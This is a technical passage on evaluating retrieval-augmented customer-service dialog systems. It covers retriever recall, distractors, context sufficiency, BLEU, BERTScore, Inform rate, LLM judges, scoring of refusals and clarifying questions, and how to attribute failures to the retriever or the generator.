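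Katsis and colleagues tried all three. The whole conversation, or even a few turns of it, consistently did worse than the latest message alone, often because the retriever kept returning the same passages. Rewriting did best. Rosenthal and colleagues found the same benefit on the harder questions of MTRAG-UN, as these values of recall@5 show:

| Retriever | MTRAG, latest message | MTRAG, rewritten | MTRAG-UN, latest message | MTRAG-UN, rewritten |
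|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (matches keywords) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| BGE-base 1.5 (compares vectors) | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Granite R2 (compares vectors) | not tested | not tested | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Elser (matches weighted terms) | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

The MTRAG result doesn't show that searching with the whole conversation was a mistake for the FutureDial-RAG baseline. Cai and colleagues trained the baseline's context encoder on customer-service dialogs with marked knowledge, so it could learn which parts of a conversation to ignore. The MTRAG retrievers weren't trained on the benchmark's conversations. A team that trains its own retriever should test both kinds of query.

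Rewriting raised Elser's recall by 0.09 on MTRAG-UN but only 0.03 on MTRAG. One likely reason is that 45.7% of MTRAG-UN questions depend on earlier turns, compared with 17.7% in MTRAG, but this explains only part of the difference. On MTRAG-UN, recall rose from 0.39 to 0.52 for questions that depend on earlier turns and from 0.40 to 0.46 for those that don't. If both groups had gained as much on MTRAG, its overall gain would still have been about 0.07. A better rewriter may well account for some of the rest, since Katsis and colleagues used Mixtral 8x7B, while Rosenthal and colleagues chose the newer GPT-OSS 20B after trying several models.

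Recall with rewritten questions therefore measures the rewriter and retriever together. Lupart and colleagues' first stage, with GPT-4.1 as the rewriter and LION-SP as the retriever, had an nDCG@5 of 0.484. The organisers' baseline, with GPT-OSS 20B and Elser, had 0.480. Because the systems differ in both parts, we can't tell from these scores which retriever is better.

To compare retrievers fairly, an evaluator should give them identical queries. To test the rewriter, the evaluator can have a person write standalone versions of a sample of questions, then run the retriever on both the human and the automatic rewrites. If recall is much higher with the human versions, the rewriter needs improvement. Lupart and colleagues mention a typical fault, which is that rewriting compresses the conversation and can drop a condition the user gave earlier. They reduce the effect of this loss by giving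 GPT-4.1 the full conversation when it reranks.

### Breaking recall down by turn and source

Elser's recall@5 on MTRAG was 0.89 on the 102 opening questions and 0.47 on the 675 later ones, so the overall score of 0.52 doesn't describe a typical turn. It is close to the lower figure only because most of the test turns come later in a conversation. If half of the questions from a company's customers opened a conversation, the same two figures would average 0.68 with no change to the retriever.

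Elser scored only 0.48 on later questions that make sense alone, against 0.42 on those that depend on the earlier conversation, so most of the drop must have a cause other than that dependence. Part of it may come from how Katsis and colleagues obtained their opening questions. They took them from existing question-answering datasets for two of the four collections, and had annotators write them from selected documents for the other two. A question written from a document tends to share its words, which makes the document easier to find, whereas later questions came out of the conversation.

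Lupart and colleagues found no clear decline in retrieval performance as conversations grew longer. They used a stronger system and a different set of questions, so it's hard to know whether better rewriting and reranking prevented the decline or the test had fewer easy opening questions.

The knowledge source can matter even more. In 2025, Cai and colleagues split the recall of their retriever on MobileCS2 between turns that needed a product entry and turns that needed an FAQ entry:

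| | Recall@1 | Recall@5 | Recall@20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product entries | 0.049 | 0.132 | 0.398 |
| FAQ entries | 0.395 | 0.649 | 0.782 |

The retriever put the right FAQ entry first eight times as often as the right product entry. A customer who asked about a product would get the wrong entry first 95% of the time. With equal numbers of both kinds of turn, the average recall@1 would be 0.22, which sounds weak but usable. A developer who saw only the average could also raise it by ten points by improving FAQ search alone, leaving product search as poor as before.

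Mobile plans are probably hard to retrieve because they are so similar. Rosenthal and colleagues also found retrieval harder in their two business collections, where Elser's recall@5 was 0.32 for banks and 0.39 for telecom companies, compared with an average of 0.52 for the other four. They point to similar wording, longer documents and dense links between pages. Missing labels may add to the gap, since annotators can easily overlook similar pages.

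The hardest source isn't always the same, however. With Elser on MTRAG, recall@5 was lowest for technical documentation, at 0.47, and slightly higher for financial advice, at 0.50. For Lupart and colleagues, financial advice was by far the hardest, with an nDCG@5 of 0.330 against 0.552 for technical documentation. Developers should rerun the breakdown on their own system instead of relying on a published one. They should also report the number of turns in each group, because the score for a group of 20 turns can easily move by ten points through chance.

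### Distracting passages

Recall depends only on the reference pieces in the top $k$, but the other pieces can also affect a language model's answer. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) gave six models one passage that contained the answer and four that didn't. In one condition, the four were weak distractors, which rarely led a model to answer when it was given them alone. In the other, they were hard distractors, which nearly always did. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower with the hard distractors, although recall and nDCG were the same in both conditions.

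For the Bilibili customer, a page of branch opening hours would be a weak distractor, and the record of a similar plan with 30 GB would be a hard one. A good retriever is more likely to return the similar plan. Trappolini and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which irrelevant passages from strong retrievers did more harm than those from weak ones. A retriever with better recall can therefore also return more harmful distractors.

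The simplest addition is precision, the share of retrieved pieces that are relevant. *Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (2026) lists it among the standard measures as "context precision". Precision falls when a system adds irrelevant text to its results. But it gives the opening hours and the 30 GB plan the same weight, and it can't exceed 0.2 when a turn has one reference piece and the generator receives five.

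Trappolini and colleagues' own measure, UDCG, distinguishes the two kinds of distractor. They show the generator each passage alone and record the probability that it answers instead of declining. Let $P$ be the sum of these probabilities over the relevant passages and $D$ the sum over the irrelevant ones. The score for a set of $k$ passages is

$$\text{UDCG} = \sigma\left(\frac{P - \gamma D}{k}\right),$$

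where $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes the result between 0 and 1, and $\gamma$ is the weight of the distractors, usually one third. Take one relevant passage with a probability of 0.9 and four distractors. If each distractor has a probability of 0.1, the score is 0.54. If each has 0.9, it's 0.49. The values are useful for comparing sets of passages but have no plain meaning of their own, unlike a recall of 0.5.

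UDCG had a rank correlation of 0.64 with answer correctness, averaged over the paper's six models and five question sets. The correlation was 0.58 for precision, 0.56 for the hit version of recall and 0.54 for nDCG, so precision gave some of the benefit with almost no extra effort. A version of UDCG that also accounted for each passage's position did no better, which suggests that order within the top five mattered little. These were single questions in English with short, checkable answers, so the size of UDCG's advantage in customer service is unknown.

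UDCG also doesn't score the retriever independently of the generator, as separate scoring is meant to do. Its values depend on a particular generator, so replacing the generator changes the retriever's score even if the retriever returns the same pieces. *Beyond Relevance* (2026), a tutorial on retrieval for language models, distinguishes usefulness to language models in general from usefulness to a specific one. Measuring usefulness to a specific model suits a company tuning one fixed system, but recall and precision are easier to interpret when comparing retrievers that many generators will use.

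### Whether the pieces are enough for an answer

A retriever can also find a relevant passage without finding everything the reply needs. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives the example "When was Parasite's director born?" One passage names the film's director, Bong Joon-ho, and another gives his year of birth. A retriever that returns the first passage and one about the film's awards scores 1 on the hit version of recall and 0.5 on the fraction version, although the generator can't answer the question from those two passages.

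*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines sufficiency without relying on marked pieces. A question $Q$ has sufficient context $C$ if there is some plausible answer $A'$ to $Q$ given the information in $C$. The context must support a definitive answer, so incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory information counts as insufficient. Suppose the retriever returns two undated records for the same plan, one listing 15 GB and the other 10 GB. Recall is perfect if annotators marked either record, but the context is insufficient because it doesn't show which record is current. Adding dates would make it sufficient.

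The definition doesn't require the answer to be true. If the retriever returns only the outdated 15 GB record, the context is sufficient for a false answer. Joren and colleagues chose this definition so that the test would work when nobody knows the right answer. As a result, neither recall nor sufficiency detects an out-of-date knowledge base.

To apply the definition at scale, they prompted Gemini 1.5 Pro to classify each question and its context. It agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases, while checking only whether the correct answer appeared in the text was right 81% of the time. The sample is small and the model is now old, so anyone using a newer model should check it against some labels of their own. In a dialog, the model also needs the conversation or a rewritten question, because "Does it work there?" has no definite answer from the retrieved text alone.

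An evaluator can report the share of turns with sufficient context next to recall, and cases where the two differ are informative. When recall is high but the context is insufficient, the retriever may have found only one of several necessary pieces, or the annotators may have marked pieces too generously. When recall is low but the context is sufficient, the retriever has often found a useful piece that nobody had marked, like the FAQ entry about Hong Kong.

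The first kind of disagreement may be common. Joren and colleagues' judge found insufficient context for 55.4% of a sample from Musique, a benchmark whose questions require several facts. The benchmark supplies the passages and labels all the sampled questions answerable. The judge probably got some of these wrong, since combining facts is hard for it too, but an error rate near 7% couldn't produce a figure that high. When the context was insufficient, the models tested still answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly, through memory, lucky guesses or knowledge that filled a gap in the passages.

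Generators do not reliably notice when the retrieved documents lack the answer. Chen and colleagues told 12 small and medium-sized models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases, but the models still answered between 40% and 99% of the questions with insufficient evidence. The researchers therefore built a separate scorer, RINSE, which checks whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model rates them as sufficient as a group. Given a sufficient and an insufficient version of the same example, RINSE scored the sufficient one higher 84% of the time, compared with 78% for a leading commercial model and 50% for chance. It takes about 37 milliseconds per question. Because it produces a ranking, a developer has to choose a cut-off before using it to count sufficient turns.

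"Sufficiency", like "recall", can refer to different calculations. *GEMS-RAG* reports an "evidence sufficiency" measure, which a result passes if it contains one relevant chunk of text, one required page or one required figure. A result that named the director of Parasite but omitted his year of birth would pass, so this measure is closer to the hit version of recall than to Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficiency.

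### When the model searches several times

Recall@k assumes one ranked list per turn. A model that controls its own searches may produce several lists or none, and there is no standard definition of recall for it. A reasonable one starts from what the generator had in front of it when it wrote the reply. If the model ran $m$ searches at turn $t$ and search $j$ returned the set $S_{t,j}$, then

$$H_t = \bigcup_{j=1}^{m} S_{t,j}, \qquad \text{recall}_t = \frac{|G_t \cap H_t|}{|G_t|}.$$

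If the system deletes or shortens earlier results to save space, $H_t$ should include only the pieces that remain at the end. If the model doesn't search at a turn that needs knowledge, $H_t$ is empty and recall is zero, so the missing search correctly counts as a failure.

Scoring each search separately against all of $G_t$ would be unfair. A model could answer the question about Parasite by searching first for the director and then for his year of birth. Each search finds half of the reference knowledge, as it should, and together they find all of it.

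The combined measure favours models that search often, because each extra search adds pieces and cannot lower recall. Four searches with five results each can supply 20 pieces, so the fair comparison is with a single search's recall@20. Evaluators should report the average number of distinct pieces, or their total length, alongside recall.

The 2025 experiments on MobileCS2 show why the decision to search belongs in the score. The model's FAQ search beat the ordinary retriever, perhaps partly because it searched only the FAQ instead of the whole knowledge base, but the model selected it in fewer than half of the turns that needed it. If the search worked equally well whether or not the model would have selected it, multiplying the share of correct decisions by the search's recall@1 shows that the right entry came first in about $0.475 \times 0.546 = 26\%$ of those turns, against 39.5% for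 the ordinary retriever. For products, the same calculation gives $0.580 \times 0.075 = 4.4\%$, slightly below the ordinary retriever's 4.9%. The system returned all of the customer's own records whenever the model selected that source, so they needed no ranking and only the decision could be wrong.

Chen and colleagues note that a model that searches repeatedly also has to decide after every search whether to stop. An evaluator can run a sufficiency judge after each search too. If the model stopped while the evidence was still insufficient, it searched too little or with the wrong words. If the evidence was already sufficient after the first of six searches, the other five used extra time and compute and may have added distractors, even if the final recall is perfect.

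## Scoring the response for coherence and informativeness

FutureDial-RAG has three automatic measures for replies. BLEU and BERTScore measure how similar a reply is to the reference response, and the Inform rate measures how often replies cover what the user asked for. Neither similarity measure uses the conversation, so they test coherence only indirectly. A reply similar to the human agent's often fits the conversation about as well, but many good replies look nothing like the agent's.

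### BLEU

Suppose a customer asks what the Bilibili card costs and includes, and the reference response is "The card costs 19.9 yuan a month and includes 15 GB of data." A system replies with the same sentence, except that it gives the price as 29.9 yuan.

BLEU dates from 2002, when researchers at IBM proposed it for machine translation. It counts how many of a reply's word sequences also occur in the reference response. FutureDial-RAG uses BLEU-4, which covers sequences of one to four words:

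- 12 of the reply's 13 single words match, so $p_1 = 12/13$.
- 10 of its 12 pairs match, so $p_2 = 10/12$.
- 8 of its 11 three-word sequences match, so $p_3 = 8/11$.
- 6 of its 10 four-word sequences match, so $p_4 = 6/10$.

The score is the geometric mean of these shares, times a penalty $B$ for replies shorter than the reference response:

$$\text{BLEU} = B\,(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad B = \min\left(1,\; e^{\,1 - \ell_{\text{reference}}/\ell_{\text{reply}}}\right).$$

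Both sentences have 13 words, so $B = 1$ and the score is 0.76, or 76 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. A reply that misquotes the price by ten yuan therefore scores about five times as high as the FutureDial-RAG baseline, which scored 14.54 overall on the development set.

Two other replies to the same question show what else affects the score:

| Reply | BLEU-4 | Price and allowance |
|---|---|---|
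| "The card costs 29.9 yuan a month and includes 15 GB of data." | 76 | Price wrong |
| "It's 19.9 yuan monthly, and you get 15 GB." | 0 | Both right |
| "The card costs 19.9 yuan a month and includes 15 GB of data and free calls." | 79 | Both right, but the free calls are invented |

The correct paraphrase scores zero because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference response. In practice, evaluators add up the matches over the whole test set before taking the mean, so one such reply adds very little to a system's score but doesn't ruin it. Cai and colleagues describe BLEU as a measure of fluency, which is hard to accept because the paraphrase is fluent and still scores zero.

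Real service calls also contain reference responses that nobody could predict. In *Information Extraction and Human-Robot Dialogue towards Real-life Tasks*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2022) built a baseline for the first FutureDial challenge on an earlier set of China Mobile calls. In one call, the customer only murmurs "mm" while the agent is talking, and the agent goes on to mention 20 yuan of free credit for each of the first three months, an offer the system could not have known would come next. After Liu and colleagues deleted or merged such turns, along with requests to repeat something, there were 15% fewer turns and their BLEU score rose from 3.79 to 4.13.

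### BERTScore

BERTScore gives credit for similar meanings as well as identical words. A language model called BERT turns each word into a vector that also reflects the words around it. Write $a_i$ for the vectors of the reply's $m$ words and $b_j$ for those of the reference response's $n$ words. Each word is paired with its closest match in the other text:

$$P = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i} \max_j \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} \max_i \cos(a_i, b_j), \qquad F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

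$P$ falls when the reply contains words with no counterpart in the reference response, and $R$ falls when the reply leaves out something in the reference. "Monthly" is close to "a month", so the correct paraphrase scores much better here than under BLEU.

A response with the wrong price still scores well. Both 19.9 and 29.9 are prices in otherwise identical sentences, so their vectors will probably be similar. If their similarity were 0.8 and every other word matched perfectly, both $P$ and $R$ would be $12.8/13 = 0.98$. These numbers are illustrative, but any measure that averages over all the words will give little weight to the price, which matters most to the customer.

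Such a mistake can easily come from the retriever. *Entriever* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a customer who wants a cheap plan with 1 GB of data. The cheapest such plan costs \$18. A retriever that judges each attribute separately gives \$8 a probability of 0.912 and \$18 only 0.368, because \$8 fits a request for a cheap plan. A generator that copies the higher-ranked price will write a fluent sentence with the wrong price.

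BERTScores also tend to be close together. In 2025, Cai and colleagues tested nine systems whose BERTScores ranged only from 0.601 to 0.668, while their Inform rates ranged from 0.002 to 0.147. *CATCH-ME if you RAG* (2026), a study of replies to hateful and false statements, reports a BERTScore of 0.888 when the model received retrieved passages and 0.895 when it received the reference passages. The gap may be real, but we can't tell from the scores whether a reader would notice a difference between the replies.

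### How the Inform rate is calculated

The definition by Cai and colleagues does not specify which turns count or whether a partial answer gets partial credit, though the published results rule out some readings. FutureDial released the evaluation scripts in May 2024. A team that wants comparable numbers should run them and state which turns the scripts cover.

The Inform rate can't be an average over all turns. Only 26% of the turns in MobileCS2 count as needing knowledge. If the other turns counted as failures, no system could score far above 0.26, but one scored 0.392 when given the reference knowledge. If they counted as automatic successes, every system would score at least about 0.7, but the baseline scored 0.092.

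The Inform rate can't be the share of fully successful dialogs either. Cai and colleagues (2025) report an Inform rate of 0.003 on a test set of 413 dialogs, but one successful dialog would give 0.002 after rounding, and two would give 0.005.

An average over the turns that need knowledge does fit the results. At the dataset's usual rate, the test set would have about 890 such turns, so two successes would give 0.002 and three would give 0.003. Both values appear in the results. An average over single requested facts could also fit, so this remains an inference from the numbers until someone checks the code.

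The reply with the wrong price answers half of the question, so it would score 0 under an all-or-nothing rule and 0.5 under a proportional one. Related work has used both kinds of rule. Liu and colleagues counted a dialog as a success only if the replies contained everything the user had requested. *Variational Latent-State GPT for Semi-Supervised Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2021) describes a turn-level measure, the share of informative attributes in the human agent's turn that also appear in the system's reply.

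The definition as written doesn't penalize false additions, because it covers only whether the requested information is present. The reply with the invented free calls gets full credit, and so would a reply that listed the price of every plan the company sells, as long as it included the right one. BLEU falls when a reply contains extra words, but a true and useful addition lowers it as much as a false one. An evaluator who wants to catch invented offers needs a separate check.

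The name "Inform rate" can also mislead readers because it has a different meaning on MultiWOZ, a widely used set of tourist-information dialogs. There, it measures how often the entities that the system provides, such as hotels, are correct. A separate measure, the Success rate, covers whether the system answered all the user's requests. FutureDial-RAG's Inform rate is closer in meaning to MultiWOZ's Success rate, so the two Inform rates shouldn't appear side by side in a table.

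### What the combined score adds up

Cai and colleagues ranked the response track by a single number:

$$\text{score} = 0.5\left(\frac{\text{BLEU}}{100} + \text{BERTScore}\right) + \text{Inform}.$$

For the baseline this gives

$$0.5\,(0.1454 + 0.639) + 0.092 = 0.073 + 0.320 + 0.092 \approx 0.484.$$

An early version of the challenge paper left out the division by 100. Anyone who uses the formula from that version and enters BLEU as 14.54 will get a score of 7.68, nearly all of it from BLEU.

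Inform accounts for half of the maximum score of 2, so in principle the formula gives information a lot of weight. But the baseline's Inform rate was so low that the similarity terms supplied 81% of its points, with BERTScore alone supplying 66%. BERTScore varied so little between systems that it adds nearly the same amount, about 0.3 points, to every system's score.

Other researchers have chosen different weights. *Knowledge-Retrieval Task-Oriented Dialog Systems with Semi-Supervision* (2023) adds the Success rate to twice the BLEU score. The usual formula for MultiWOZ adds BLEU to half the sum of Inform and Success. When all the metrics are on a scale of 0 to 100, one point of BLEU is worth two points of Success in both formulas, but only half a point of Inform in FutureDial-RAG.

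The choice of formula can change which system scores higher. In the 2025 experiments, GPT-3.5 with five example dialogs scored 0.495 when it chose its own searches and 0.493 when an ordinary retriever supplied the knowledge. The version that chose its own searches had the better Inform rate, 0.082 against 0.059, while the version with the ordinary retriever had the better BLEU score, 20.6 against 18.0. If the organisers had instead added Inform to twice BLEU, the totals would have been 0.442 and 0.471, reversing the order.

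### Most of the score without any knowledge

A more basic problem shows up when a system has no knowledge base at all. Cai and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on customer-service dialogs and had it reply from the conversation alone. They also trained and tested the same model with retrieved knowledge. Here are the points that each measure contributed, along with those of a GPT-3.5 system that could search but had no example dialogs:

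| System | BLEU | BERTScore | Inform | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, no knowledge base | 0.087 | 0.326 | 0.011 | 0.424 |
| GPT-2 with a retriever | 0.111 | 0.334 | 0.145 | 0.590 |
| GPT-3.5, choosing its own searches | 0.052 | 0.310 | 0.033 | 0.395 |

GPT-2 without a knowledge base got 72% of the better system's score while providing almost none of the requested information. If the Inform rate covers about 890 turns, GPT-2 alone succeeded in about ten of them, compared with about 130 for the version with a retriever.

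The combined score puts these two systems in the right order, and Inform accounts for about 80% of the gap between them. But in the third row, GPT-3.5 ranks below GPT-2 without a knowledge base, even though GPT-3.5 gave the requested information three times as often. A company choosing between those two by the combined score would pick the system that has no information about its products.

GPT-2 had learned to imitate the style of the company's agents, which raises similarity whether or not the response contains any facts. GPT-3.5, also without a knowledge base, showed the same effect on a smaller scale when given five example dialogs. Its BLEU score rose from 4.81 to 11.4 and its combined score from 0.328 to 0.382, while its Inform rate fell from 0.003 to 0.002.

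These results show how the metric behaves, but not what current systems can do, because both models are very old. A current model that writes in a different style from the agents would have the same problem. Before trusting a combined score, an evaluator can run the same system without its knowledge base and see what it scores. Only the points above that score are evidence that the system uses its knowledge.

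### Human ratings

People can judge coherence directly, since they can read the conversation. For the first FutureDial challenge, Liu and colleagues had five China Mobile employees talk to the baseline system, at least ten dialogs each, and score it from 1 to 5 on three scales:

- Success is whether the system accomplished what the user wanted. The average was 2.24.
- Coherency is whether its replies followed logically from the conversation. The average was 2.18.
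- Fluency is how well the sentences read. The average was 2.76.

The testers held live conversations, so a misleading reply at turn two could spoil turn three, which can't happen with stored dialogs. But they rated only one system, so we can't tell from the ratings whether the scales would separate a good system from a mediocre one. And with five raters, the scores depend heavily on how strict each rater was.

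Informativeness is harder to ask raters about than coherence because papers define it differently. It can mean that a reply adds new content to the conversation, that the content is specific, or that it agrees with a reference. The reply "You get 30 GB a month for any app" is new and specific, although it describes the wrong plan. A rater needs the customer's record to catch this error.

Katsis and colleagues wrote MTRAG's reference responses to meet a related standard, completeness. A complete reply includes all the information in the passages that is relevant to the question. Completeness is easier to check because the rater has the passages, but it can favour long replies. If a record lists six conditions and the customer needs one, a reply with all six is more complete but may be less helpful.

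Raters should score coherence and informativeness separately, since the two can move in opposite directions. In *HybriDialogue* (2022), an older study of conversations about Wikipedia text and tables, a model without reference material scored higher on coherence than one with it (3.88 to 3.59) but lower on informativeness (3.13 to 3.49). Averaging the two scales gives 3.51 and 3.54, so a single overall rating could easily have hidden both differences.

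*CATCH-ME if you RAG* reports a similar trade-off with a newer model, Qwen3 8B. Replies written from the reference passages did best on every measure except relevance. The paper attributes this to the need to work in outside evidence, which makes the model stick a little less closely to what the user wrote. Similarly, an agent on a phone call might answer a question about price by reading out the whole record.

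Raters should also judge coherence without seeing the customer's record, as the DSTC9 raters did for appropriateness. If they see the record first, they may mark a reply down for coherence because they know it is false.

### Comparing the reply with the knowledge

Human ratings are slow, so researchers also compare replies with the reference knowledge automatically. Knowledge F1 counts the words that the two have in common. If the reply has $m$ words, the reference knowledge has $q$ words and they share $s$, then

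$$\text{precision} = \frac{s}{m}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{s}{q}, \qquad \text{Knowledge F1} = \frac{2s}{m+q}.$$

Suppose the record has nine words: "Bilibili monthly card, 19.9 yuan, 15 GB, mainland China". The correct paraphrase, which scored zero on BLEU, also has nine words and shares five with the record, so its Knowledge F1 is $10/18 = 0.56$. The reply with the wrong price scores 0.36. Unlike BLEU, Knowledge F1 ranks the two replies correctly, because it doesn't depend on how the human agent phrased things.

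Knowledge F1 still only counts words, though. The reference response itself scores only 0.45, since most of its words are ordinary ones like "costs" and "includes" that aren't in the record. Correcting the wrong price in that sentence adds just 0.09. A system that pasted the whole record into the chat would score 1, even if that looked odd in the conversation. Knowledge F1 is therefore most useful alongside a coherence rating.

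Katsis and colleagues combine comparisons of both kinds in a measure they call RB_alg, where RB stands for "reference-based". It is the harmonic mean of three scores:

$$\text{RB}_{\text{alg}} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{\text{BERT-Recall}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{ROUGE-L}} + \dfrac{1}{\text{BERT-K-Precision}}}.$$

BERT-Recall is the $R$ of BERTScore and measures how much of the reference response the reply covers. ROUGE-L depends on the longest series of words that the reply and the reference response share in the same order. BERT-K-Precision works like the $P$ of BERTScore but compares the reply with the reference passages, so it falls when a reply contains material that isn't in them.

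RB_alg is a harmonic mean, so it stays close to the lowest of its three component scores. If a correct reply scores 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 because its wording differs from the reference response, its RB_alg is 0.54, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. This is useful when the low score reflects a fault in the reply, but it unfairly penalizes correct replies that paraphrase the reference.

ROUGE-L may also favour some models on MTRAG. The reference responses are edited Mixtral replies, and even after editing they had an average ROUGE-L of 60.7 with the originals. A model that writes like Mixtral therefore has an advantage over one that gives the same facts in different words. Having people rewrite a sample of the reference responses from scratch would be an easy way to test how large this advantage is.

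### LLM judges

A language model can compare meanings instead of counting words. In RB_llm, the companion measure on MTRAG, an LLM judge grades each reply against the reference response. Its correlation with human preference was 0.33, against 0.24 for RB_alg. The judge did better, but neither measure is a good guide to which of two replies a person would prefer. Averages over hundreds of turns can still be informative if the errors are mostly random, but much less so if the measure consistently favours a certain style, because a larger sample doesn't remove that bias.

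*RAD-Bench* (2024), another multi-turn benchmark, gives its judge reference knowledge points that a good reply should contain. For the Bilibili card, these might be that it costs 19.9 yuan, includes 15 GB and works only in mainland China. An evaluator could have a judge mark each point as covered, missing or contradicted. The reply with the wrong price would then have one point covered, one missing and one contradicted, which would give a developer far more information than a grade of 6 out of 10.

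This is close to an Inform rate that tolerates paraphrase and records errors. It misses the invented claim about free calls, which neither covers nor contradicts any of the three points. To find statements that the retrieved pieces don't support, the judge would also need to see those pieces. Faithfulness measures, such as MTRAG's RL_F, check for such statements.

An LLM judge also becomes less reliable when people build systems to score well on it. In AIcrowd's *Final Evaluation Process*, the scoring rules for a dialog competition, the organisers had confirmed that their judge correlated well with human ratings, but they feared that the correlation would weaken as teams kept improving their models against it. They rescaled the judge's score from 1–5 to 0–1 and averaged it with BLEURT, a trained measure of similarity to a reference response. The top eight teams then went on to human evaluation.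 A team would have to exploit two quite different measures to reach that stage undeservedly.

Averaging gives every measure the same weight, even if some are more useful than others. A model can instead learn how to combine them. *Combining Multiple Metrics for Evaluating Retrieval-Augmented Conversations* (2024) did this for word-based and learned measures, and correlation with human ratings rose by a further 9.9% on one set of casual conversations and 5.0% on another. These gains are modest, and a company would need its own human ratings to train such a model. People may also want different things from a phone company than from casual conversation.

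### Scoring "I don't know"

All the measures so far assume that the knowledge base contains an answer. When it doesn't, the best reply is to admit it, and similarity is a poor test of whether a reply does that. "I don't have that information" and "Sorry, our documents don't mention this" both admit that the answer is missing, but the only word they share is "don't", so their BLEU-4 score is zero.

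Katsis and colleagues therefore make the score depend on whether the question has an answer and whether the reply declines to give one:

| | Reply declines | Reply attempts an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable question | 0 | The ordinary score |
| Unanswerable question | 1 | 0 |

The rule is simple and mostly sensible, but it makes declining attractive. Suppose a system thinks there is a probability $q$ that the question is answerable, and its answers to answerable questions usually score $s$. Attempting an answer earns $qs$ on average, and declining earns $1 - q$. Declining is the better bet whenever

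$$q < \frac{1}{1+s}.$$

If the system's answers usually score 0.6, it does better by declining whenever $q$ is below 0.625. So it should sometimes decline even when the question probably has an answer. This happens because a correct refusal always earns a full point, while a good answer rarely does under the ordinary scores. For a phone company this may be too cautious, or not cautious enough if a wrong answer about a contract is expensive.

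The average also depends on the mix of questions. A system that declined everything would average about 0.07 on MTRAG's answerable and unanswerable turns, but nearly 0.25 in the SemEval competition, which had many more unanswerable questions. Results are clearer when the average is reported with how often the system declined when it should have answered and how often it answered when it should have declined.

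If the answer is in the knowledge base but the retriever missed it, the operator would want the generator to decline, yet the table still gives that response a zero. The zero is fair as a score for the whole system, because the customer got no answer, but it shouldn't count against the generator.

MTRAG also has partially answerable questions. A customer might ask what the card costs and whether the price will go up next year, when the record has only the price. The right reply is "It's 19.9 yuan a month, but I don't know about next year." A judge who had to label that reply as either an answer or a refusal would get half of it wrong, so the evaluator can split the question in two and apply the table to each half.

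### Clarifying questions

A clarifying question is coherent but contains no requested information, so it counts as a failure under the Inform rate. It doesn't fit the table for refusals either, since asking which season of *Grey's Anatomy* the user means is neither an answer nor an admission of ignorance. MTRAG-UN labels user questions that need clarification as underspecified, and an evaluator can use this label to score the clarifying replies separately. The main criterion is whether the reply asks for the missing detail, so "Which season do you mean?" should score higher than "Could you tell me more?"

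There can be more than one good reply. If the passages give premiere dates for three seasons, listing all three may serve the user better than a clarifying question, but a judge who has only the reference response might mark the list down. The scoring instructions should specify when a list is acceptable, since a list of 40 phone plans, for example, would be too long.

Evaluators should also count unnecessary questions. A system that asks "Which plan do you mean?" when the customer named the plan two turns earlier has failed on coherence, but it might still score very well on a test of only underspecified turns. Including ordinary turns in the test exposes the failure. Stored dialogs can't show whether a clarifying question helped, because the customer in the log never heard it. Somebody has to play the customer and answer the question, as the China Mobile employees did.

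## Testing which part caused a bad response

Separate scores for the retriever and the generator don't show how much the replies would improve if one of them got better. A short formula gives a first estimate. Let $r$ be the share of turns for which the retriever finds the needed knowledge, $a$ the share of good replies when it does, and $b$ the share when it doesn't. Then

$$\text{share of good replies} = ra + (1-r)b.$$

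This has the same form as the earlier formula for correct answers, but $b$ covers any success without the needed knowledge, such as an answer from memory or a good guess from a related piece. Suppose $r = 0.6$, $a = 0.8$ and $b = 0.1$:

| | r | a | b | Good replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present system | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 52% |
| Better retriever | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 66% |
| Better generator | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 58% |
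| Both | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 74% |

The better retriever comes out ahead in the table mostly because $r$ rises by 20 points and $a$ by only ten. Ten more points of $r$ would raise the share of good replies by $10(a-b) = 7$ points, and ten more points of $a$ would raise it by $10r = 6$. The choice therefore depends mostly on which ten-point gain is easier to achieve.

Improving the retriever alone adds 14 points and improving the generator alone adds 6, but improving both adds 22. The extra two points come from turns that need both improvements. A team that upgrades the retriever first will therefore credit it with 14 points and the generator with 8, while a team that upgrades the generator first will credit the retriever with 16 and the generator with 6. Both teams are right, so no single number measures how much of the problem the retriever causes.

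### Why a better retriever can disappoint

The formula assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same when $r$ changes. This assumption often fails, because the turns a retriever misses tend to be harder in other ways too. If the generator succeeds on only half of the newly covered turns, the better retriever gives $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 60\%$ good replies instead of 66%.

The same pattern appears in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026), which tested language models on questions that take several facts to answer. The paper paired a single-question test with a conversation about the same question. On the HotpotQA dataset, retrievers found all the evidence for both the single question and the conversation in 47% of the pairs. The single-question answers in those pairs scored 78.5 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the right answer. On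 questions that need four facts, retrievers found everything in only 0.5% of the pairs, and even then the answers scored 47.0.

A change that raises $r$ can also lower $a$. In *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), retrieving more passages made it more likely that the right one was among them, but answer quality peaked at a moderate number of passages and then fell. A team that goes from five passages to 20 therefore can't put the new recall into the formula and keep the old $a$.

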